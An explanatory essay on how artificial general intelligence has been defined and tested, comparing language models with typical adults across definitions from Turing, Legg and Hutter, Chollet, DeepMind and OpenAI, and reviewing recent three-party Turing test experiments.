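# Tests for artificial general intelligence, and whether any of them separates current language models from typical humans

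## What must a test of general intelligence do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with abilities as broad as people's. Definitions differ, and observers who agree on what a system can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Researchers have long tried to settle the matter with tests. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Later proposals include IQ tests, unfamiliar puzzles and games, paid jobs, and the criteria that forecasting websites have set for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

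People can take most of these tests too, so it makes sense to compare machines with ordinary people under the same rules. A test that most people pass and current machines fail would be good evidence that people still have some ability the machines lack. If nobody can find such a test, it becomes harder to deny that machines have reached the ordinary human level, though this would not prove that they have.

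### Models, agents and harnesses

The machines in question are language models, which are large neural networks that developers train mainly to predict text. Today developers usually also train them to reason at length, use tools and read images. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop, showing it a situation, carrying out the action it picks and showing it the result. The harness may also store notes for the model to consult later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together.

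A model's harness can account for nearly all of its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports trials of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on small video games that come without instructions. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their human designers' strategies, and it excludes them from its official leaderboard.

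Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the model may not be separable from its tools, and testing the model alone reveals little about the product that people use. They concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Whether a comparison with people is fair depends largely on the harness, the software around the model. Storage for notes gives a model roughly what a notebook gives a person, but a ready-made strategy for the game is closer to coaching, and it would be unfair to compare a coached model with uncoached people.

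### What makes a test operational

An operational test fixes the tasks, the conditions and the pass mark in advance, so that two observers would agree on who passed. Anthropic applies the same standard to single tasks, where two experts in the subject, working independently, should reach the same verdict on an attempt. This is hard to achieve. In one set of programming tasks, the instructions could leave out where to save a script while the automatic check looked for it in one particular place, so a competent agent could fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic's engineers say that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. Anyone looking for a test that models fail should therefore check that people pass it with the same instructions.

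A test must also specify the number of attempts, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and on all three tries only about 42% of the time. Whether it passes therefore depends on whether the tester requires one success or three.

Turing's game, as he described it, was not operational in this sense. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he did not specify how long a conversation should last or how many games to play before judging the machine, and scholars still disagree about how to score the game. Two people could therefore run "the Turing test" on the same program and honestly report opposite results.

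### When a test separates models from people

A test separates current models from typical humans if the models fail it and at least half of adults pass it under the same conditions. A typical human is an adult near the middle of the general population who was not selected or specially trained for the task. The result applies only to the models available at the time, because later models may pass. For example, websites have long used distorted-text puzzles to keep programs out, on the assumption that most people can read the text and programs can't, but programs got better at reading it.

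Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to tools. In their example, if a machine can search the internet during a memory test on historical events, the test no longer measures its memory, and a person who has to answer unaided is taking a different test. At the very least, they argue, people should get the tools that the machines are expected to use.

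There are four possible outcomes:

| | Current models pass | Current models fail |
|---|---|---|
| **At least half of adults pass** | No separation. On this task the models are at least good enough to meet a mark that typical people meet. | Separation. Typical people can do something here that the models cannot. |
| **Fewer than half of adults pass** | No separation. The models do something that most people cannot, which may reflect a narrow skill. | No separation. The task is too hard for most people as well, so the models' failure does not set them apart. |

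Only the top right cell, where typical humans pass and models fail, is a separation. A very hard science exam that every model fails belongs in the bottom right cell, because most humans would fail it too. It doesn't show that machines fall short of human intelligence, though it is easy to misread that way. A machine's success in the bottom left cell doesn't show general intelligence either, since a pocket calculator beats nearly everyone at long division and nobody considers it generally intelligent.

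### What failing shows and what passing shows

Failing a test rules out general intelligence only if passing it is a necessary condition, meaning that nothing could be generally intelligent without passing. Passing establishes general intelligence only if it is a sufficient condition, meaning that nothing could pass without being generally intelligent. Passing a test can be either one without being the other, and for many tests it is neither.

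Turing meant his game as a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one, and recognised that an intelligent machine might play it badly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti instead treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, so they would rule out a machine that fails.

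It is hard to show that passing any test of behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature that behaves just like a person by using a giant look-up table, which stores a response to every input it could ever meet. Block held that it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". One reply is that nobody could build it. Drew McDermott calculated that a table covering a conversation of only 50 exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. But a machine might still take other shortcuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a weaker reading, on which success makes it more likely that the machine is intelligent, especially after many long games against skilled opponents. That seems the sensible way to treat a pass on most tests in use today.

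Giving a test to people is a simple way to check whether passing it is necessary for general intelligence. If it were, every person who failed would lack general intelligence. Hardly anyone wants to say that of a large part of the adult population, so passing a test that many adults fail is a poor candidate for a necessary condition. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. His standard relies on tests that people can pass. He did not treat success on the foundation's first puzzle series as sufficient for general intelligence, because those puzzles cover only a narrow domain.

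### Why half of adults?

Setting the cutoff at half of adults is a choice, but it matches the ordinary meaning of "typical", since the person in the middle can pass a test that half of adults pass. It also simplifies the criterion for tests with numerical scores. There is a pass mark that half of adults reach and the model misses exactly when the median adult outscores the model, so nobody needs to argue about where to set it.

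A test can separate models from typical humans even if up to half of adults fail it. Failing such a test can show that a model falls below the typical person, but not that it lacks something every generally intelligent being must have, unless we also conclude that all the people who failed lack it.

Raising the cut to 90% of adults removes most of this difficulty. A test would then qualify only if the model scored below the tenth percentile of adults. Fewer tests would qualify, and a puzzle that 60% of people solve would drop out. The remaining tests would be stronger evidence, because a defender of the model could no longer reply that a great many people fail them too. Showing that a test qualifies would also take more work. If nine people in a sample of ten volunteers pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all adults who would pass runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, which is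 enough to show that more than half would pass but not that 90% would.

The choice of passing score matters even more when a machine has to pass several tests at once. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and hold that a system below the human median on any of them has a significant weakness. Few people would reach the median on all ten. If the faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would. Under the same assumption, if the passing score were low enough for 90% of people to pass on each faculty, about 35% would pass on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true shares are higher, but most people can still fail at least one test even when most people pass each test.

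### Which humans?

Test designers often write of "human performance" as if it were one number. They use at least five standards:

- **The median adult** is the person in the middle of the general population.
- **The well-educated adult** is the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal from 2025. Burnell and colleagues set a lower bar, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
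- **The expert** has trained for the kind of task in the test.
- **The best of a group** is whoever scored highest among the people tested. Burnell and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile as a more stable substitute, since it is difficult to say how uncertain a maximum is.
- **A panel taken together** gets credit for a task if enough of its members solved it. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test if at least two of them completed it independently.

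A hypothetical test shows how much the choice of human comparison group matters. Suppose researchers write 20 problems that involve planning a day of errands from a bus timetable, a map and a list of opening hours. They give the problems to ten ordinary adults, a group of graduates, a professional dispatcher and a model, which solves 15.

| Human standard | Problems solved | The model, with 15 |
|---|---|---|
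| Median adult | 11 | Ahead |
| Well-educated adult (median graduate) | 14 | Ahead |
| Best of the ten adults | 17 | Behind |
| Expert (the dispatcher) | 18 | Behind |
| The ten adults as a panel | 20 | Behind |

The panel scores 20 because at least two of its ten members solved each problem, although nobody solved them all. A newspaper could truthfully report that humans scored 100% and the model 75%, or that the model beat the average person by four problems. No pass mark would make this test meet the separation criterion, because the model also passes at any mark low enough for the median adult to pass (11 or less). The gap between an individual and a panel can be large in practice. Kamradt told Scientific American that on the foundation's second puzzle series, the average person scored 66%, while five to ten people together had all the answers.

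### Does the score mean what it seems to mean?

A test may be operational and separate models from people but still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure.

Researchers use a ten-word vocabulary quiz as a rough proxy for general intelligence. The quiz is part of the General Social Survey, which has questioned representative samples of American adults since 1972, and it gives five possible meanings for each word. It takes a few minutes and requires almost no reasoning, yet its scores correlate at 0.71 with those on an IQ exam developed by the US military, according to *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States*. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.5, so the quiz accounts for about half of the variation in the exam's scores. *Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship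 with Crystallized Intelligence?* (2024) uses the quiz as a proxy, but also notes that verbal scores depend on education. One plausible reason the proxy works is that people pick up most words from context, so those who work out meanings more quickly end up knowing more words.

A program that looks each word up in a dictionary would get ten out of ten on the vocabulary quiz, but we would learn nothing about its intelligence. Vocabulary is linked to reasoning because of how people learn words, and the program didn't learn them that way. A language model falls somewhere between the person and the dictionary. It was trained on every common word in thousands of contexts, but its perfect score doesn't show how well it would handle a new kind of problem. The quiz can also be misleading about people, since a brilliant engineer who has just begun to learn English would do badly.

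Low validity can also make a machine look worse than it is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models, and found that 21.1% of the tests required answers in a special format, which can itself cause errors. The choice of questions may distort the result in either direction. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would be a bad guide to how it handles larger numbers.

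A fixed procedure makes a test's results repeatable, but its designers still need some evidence that the results bear on intelligence. Some philosophers of science would once have rejected this requirement. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which we measure it. Taken strictly, this makes length by ruler and length by light beam two concepts, and it implies as many intelligences as there are intelligence tests, each test valid by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this position as extreme.

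Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, published between 2018 and 2024, offered any evidence for the construct validity of their test. Only 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline, so about two thirds of the articles don't show whether most people would pass their test.

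## How has general intelligence been defined, and what test does each definition imply?

Whether a test is valid depends on what it is meant to measure, and researchers have defined general intelligence in several ways. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do nearly any work that calls for human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book he published with Cassio Pennachin.

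### Solving varied problems

Goertzel and Pennachin defined AGI loosely and admitted that the term was not fully well defined. Burnell and colleagues quote them as saying that AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to deal with problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

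To turn this definition into a test, an examiner would have to write problems that did not exist when the developers built the machine, such as a newly invented card game, the by-laws of an imaginary town, or a faulty appliance with an odd manual. The examiner would let the machine study each one and then see how well it did. Self-understanding is harder to test, but the examiner could ask the machine to predict which problems it will get wrong. The definition has no pass mark, because "reasonable", "variety" and "complex" are too vague to set one.

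A typical adult passes on nearly any reading, because most adults have learned many things they weren't born knowing, such as how to drive or fill in a tax form. Whether a language model passes depends largely on what counts as learning. Suppose a user explains a new card game to a model after its training has ended. The model may play well from the explanation, but its parameters don't change, and it won't retain the game in the next conversation unless its harness stores notes. Goertzel and Pennachin's wording leaves unclear whether this counts as learning.

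Goertzel later proposed a more definite test, which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes. In this "robot college student test", a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn its degree. Universities already have fixed tasks and pass marks, so the test is close to operational. But most of the world's adults have no degree, and it is hard to say how many of them could earn one, so it isn't clear that a typical human would pass.

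### Doing the jobs people do for pay

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, according to Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of jobs they can do would measure progress. Nilsson claimed that machines with human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people perform for pay. The sample jobs in his lecture slides included receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, financial examiner and computer programmer.

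People as a group pass this test by definition, since the list is made up of jobs that people do, but an individual does very badly. If the list has 1,000 jobs and a typical adult could do 20 of them acceptably starting tomorrow, that adult scores 2%. A machine that scored 30% could do fifteen times as many jobs as that adult and would still be a long way from passing.

Nilsson also argued that researchers should build "educable" systems, which could learn any of these jobs. This suggests a more generous test, in which the candidate is trained before each job. A typical adult would do much better on this test, because most people could learn to be a receptionist or a roofer's helper, though fewer would make good programmers. However, nobody could take the whole test, because training for a profession takes years. A person could be tested in only a handful of jobs, and their ability to learn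 the others would have to be guessed.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn the phrase into a formula. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs and chess programs, so they left out human jobs and exams.

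In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game or task fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

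The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **μ** is one environment. **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
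- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. With these weights, an agent that tries simple explanations first will do well on average.

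For a toy calculation, suppose there are only two environments. One is a game from Legg and Hutter's paper in which the agent has two possible moves and earns a reward whenever its move differs from the one before. The other is chess. Suppose their shortest descriptions take 3 bits and 10 bits (realistic figures would be far larger), and that a chess computer and a simple learning program collect these rewards:

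| | Alternating game (weight 2^(−3) = 0.125) | Chess (weight 2^(−10) ≈ 0.00098) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess computer | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.113 |

The simple learner scores about 115 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked, because such a program has some success in a great many environments, while Deep Blue succeeds in only one.

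Nobody can calculate the true value of Υ for any interesting agent, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is not computable. We can find a short program that describes something, but to prove that it is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running whenever we checked, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop.

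Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they have given a definition, not a practical test. They compare their approach to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for good approximations. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the formula is impractical, but the approximations still have to be found. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to find one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the problem "not straightforward".

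The weights are also open to dispute. *Universal Intelligence* notes that switching to another reference computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But even a few bits matter, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If another computer needed 10 more bits to describe the alternating game and no more to describe chess, the chess computer in the toy example would score nearly five times as high as the simple learner. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor should not be the basis for weighting them.

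We don't know whether a typical human would pass. The formula gives a score but no pass mark. The obvious pass mark would be the median adult's score, but nobody knows what that is. Legg and Hutter think it might not be very high, because much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses, and that specialization would be of little use in most of the environments in E.

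### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for where an agent's skill came from, but François Chollet thinks this matters most. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person's skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence because nobody is born with it, but a chess program's skill is not, and neither is the dictionary program's vocabulary.

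Chollet defines intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where "its" refers to the system, and the measure takes account of what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the task differed from the practice. For tasks with a set standard of success, the formula is:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

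- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω** is the value we place on solving it.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and **Pr(C)** is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.
- **P** stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training starts.
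- **E** stands for experience, the share that training supplies. Only information that is both relevant and new to the learner counts.
- **GD** stands for generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if we combine the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet measures all three shares against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. He illustrates generalization difficulty with labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the one at 0.15 is labelled "true", so the simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on a third point, at −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the third correctly. A learner that keeps only what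 it needed in training can therefore fail on new cases.

In a hypothetical comparison, two learners take up a new board game. The shortest program for playing it well is 1,000 bits long. Both learners are certain to succeed and end up playing equally well, and ω and θ are both 1.

| | Newcomer | Veteran of similar games |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 700 bits, or 0.7 |
| Experience (E) | 400 bits, or 0.4 | 100 bits, or 0.1 |
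| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 500 bits, or 0.5 | 200 bits, or 0.2 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

The newcomer scores four times as high, although an onlooker would probably have guessed the opposite after seeing the veteran master the game with a quarter of the practice. If the newcomer managed to learn the game in only half of all attempts, the score would drop to 0.5, still twice the veteran's. A program that could play from the start would have priors close to 1 and almost no generalization difficulty, so it would score near zero however well it played.

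Nobody can compute these quantities exactly either, because they are defined in terms of shortest programs, as K is. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition, and the test it implies doesn't need exact values. The examiner chooses tasks that are new to everyone, ensures that all candidates start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, gives them equal practice and compares the results. Chollet would limit the required knowledge to what developmental psychologists think people are born with or nearly so, such as the ideas that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and that small quantities can be added. This excludes knowledge of language and even of what arrows mean. The ARC-AGI puzzles are his attempt at such a test.

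ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", but the pass mark this implies depends on which humans are meant. Half of adults would pass by definition if the mark is set at the median adult, while most people would fail if it is set at the quickest learners.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply to language models. If everything a model read in training counts as priors, it has large priors for almost any task that people have written about, and it could solve all of those tasks and still score badly. The measure hardly penalizes knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a model can still score well on a truly new one. But the result then depends on whether the task resembles anything in the training data, which is very hard to check across trillions of words.

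### Levels instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold for general intelligence with a series of levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* reviews earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. One principle is to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so consciousness is not required. Another is to consider what a system could do if deployed, because legal or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

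Their grid has two dimensions, performance and generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives these thresholds for performance, above a Level 0 for things that involve no AI:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | On a par with an unskilled person, or a little above |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
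| 4. Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can reach any level in a narrow field or in general, and a general system must also be able to do things like learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a narrow Virtuoso. They rate the chatbots of about 2024 as general but only Emerging. They also criticize the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of it.

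The implied test is a large set of varied tasks that a sample of skilled adults has also done. A Competent AGI would at least match the median of those adults on most of the tasks. It isn't clear how many count as "most", or who should choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival ways of judging claims about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

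A typical adult's place on the grid depends on what "skilled" means. If it only means having the basic skill, so that a writing task compares the adult with everyone who can read and write, a typical adult will be near the 50th percentile on many everyday tasks and might just count as Competent. If it means practising the skill seriously, a typical adult is skilled at one or two things and an unskilled human at everything else, which fits the description of Level 1, where the chatbots of 2024 were. On this reading, no individual is a Competent general intelligence, because nobody matches the median accountant, translator, programmer and so on through most of the list.

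### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a stricter standard than Nilsson's, which required only that a system do a job acceptably, because the system must now do the work better than people and without much supervision.

A tester would need to list the kinds of work, give each one a weight and compare the system with people who do that work. The choice of weights could decide the result. Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours. A system that outperformed people at all desk work and at nothing else would be an AGI if the tester weighted work by wages, but not by hours. No person would pass with either weighting. A typical worker is by definition about average in one occupation, and even the best surgeon doesn't outperform other people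 at most kinds of work.

ARC Prize rejects definitions of this sort as measures of intelligence, though it grants that automating most valuable work is a useful goal. It repeats Chollet's objection that developers can make a system skilled at a job by giving it enough data. Employers and governments have good reason to care about what a system can do, however it learned to do it, but that is a reason to measure economic impact, which need not be the same as intelligence.

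Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that for several years Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, they had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is measurable, but it is a poor test of general intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a very good advertising program and no human would meet the threshold.

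In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They gave no criteria and named no members, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out, so outsiders could not have predicted the panel's decision.

The question seems to have lost its financial importance under the current agreement, which the companies announced on April 27, 2026. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but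 the companies have announced no procedure for deciding when AGI has arrived.

### One system, several verdicts

The definitions measure different things, so a system can meet one and fail another. Suppose that desk work makes up most of the value in the economy, and that a system outperforms people at every kind of desk work using what it learned in training, but cannot learn anything new. It would meet a definition based on economically valuable work and fail one based on the ability to learn new skills.

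| Definition | The office system | A typical adult |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Fails, because it cannot learn to solve new problems | Passes |
| Nilsson | Does all the desk jobs and none of the manual ones | Can do a small share of the jobs |
| Legg and Hutter | Score unknown, no pass mark | Score unknown, no pass mark |
| Chollet | Scores near zero | Passes if the median adult is the standard |
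| Morris and colleagues | Not general, because it cannot learn new skills | Emerging or Competent, depending on who counts as skilled |
| OpenAI | Passes | Fails |

The typical adult passes Goertzel and Pennachin's test and fails OpenAI's, while the office system does the reverse. The definitions also disagree about actual systems. The chatbots of 2024 reached the lowest level of AGI on the DeepMind grid but fell far short of OpenAI's standard.

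A bar that no individual meets can be reasonable for predicting a program's effect on the economy. A company can run thousands of copies of one program, each doing a different job, so it makes sense to compare the program with the whole workforce. But that comparison is a poor guide to whether the program is as intelligent as a person, because every individual worker would also fail OpenAI's test. Chollet's definition and the 2025 proposal that compares machines with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains avoid this problem because they use an individual as the standard.

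## Can a conversation still tell people and language models apart?

Turing's imitation game also takes an individual as its standard, because it sets a machine against one person at a time. In his first version, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator who cannot see them. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), he asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the man played.

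This pass mark depends on how often men fool the interrogator. If they do so in 40% of games, the machine must as well. People often cite a fixed mark of fooling 30% of judges instead. That number comes from a forecast in Turing's paper, quoted in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009). He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

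### Two players or three

In 1952 Turing described a simpler game with a single contestant, who is either a person or a machine. The judge can call every contestant human, or every contestant a machine, so people and machines can both do well or both do badly. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in one such test, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, and real people did so in only 66%.

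In the three-party Turing test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and knows that exactly one of them is human. This should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges in earlier three-party experiments detected older language models more than 90% of the time.

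### The five-minute experiment

Jones and Bergen, both cognitive scientists, first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with the witness and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The median game had only eight messages.

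The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with two prompts. The minimal prompt instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The controls were GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. If judges had failed to identify even ELIZA as a machine, a good result for the other models might only have meant that the judges were guessing.

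The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked each witness as the human, over 1,023 games in all:

| Machine | Undergraduates picked the machine | Prolific workers picked the machine | Both groups picked the machine | Both groups picked the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
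| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

### What this implies for the people

The judge must pick exactly one of the two witnesses as human, so a person's score depends heavily on the opponent. Judges picked the person 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 77% of the time against ELIZA, though the people in both cases came from the same pool.

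No pass mark would separate GPT-4.5 from typical humans on this test. A mark that failed the model would have to be above 73%, and at most 37% of people could reach it, though the true share is surely much lower. People won 27% of their games on average, so for 37% of them to win 73% of their games, everybody else would have to lose every time.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never outperform people at this game, and that the best possible score is 50%. By that standard, the model's 73% win rate would count as a failure. The score does help tell the model from people to some extent, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. But Jones and Bergen note that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might win far more than half of the games, and a rule against winning too often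 would disqualify that person too.

### Longer talks and newer models

Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with games of fifteen minutes instead of five. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and 205 Prolific workers played 396 games. The median conversation with each witness had 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with the extra time, they did no better than chance against either language model.

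Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people played three-party games against ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the end, 17 judges correctly picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were too unsure to count. Many judges thought that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. They gave this as a reason in 23 interim assessments, only 2 of which were correct.

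The Finnish study counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is lenient in a small experiment. With 17 correct out of 33 definite verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%, so the judges may have had a modest ability to tell the model from a human. The model also had instructions to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

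Human and model answers can still differ in ways that people miss. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed over 3,800 judges pairs of written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstanding. When people looked for the human answer, their sensitivity (where zero means guessing) fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 itself scored about 2.0 as a judge. A simple statistical program using features such as typos and punctuation identified GPT-5's answers with about 93% accuracy. A machine judge might therefore still tell people and models apart, though features like punctuation are poor evidence of a difference in intelligence.

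Machines may be easier to identify in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. That figure combines dialogues between two people with dialogues involving a machine, so it doesn't show how often judges mistook a person for a machine.

### Does experience help the judge?

Experience with language models seems to help judges only a little. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often had a consistent effect, in either the short or the long games. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but no better when asked to pick out the person's. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites an earlier public test in which familiarity with language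 models did help people detect GPT-4. The paper proposes using a preliminary round to find the most skilful judges and letting only them test the machines.

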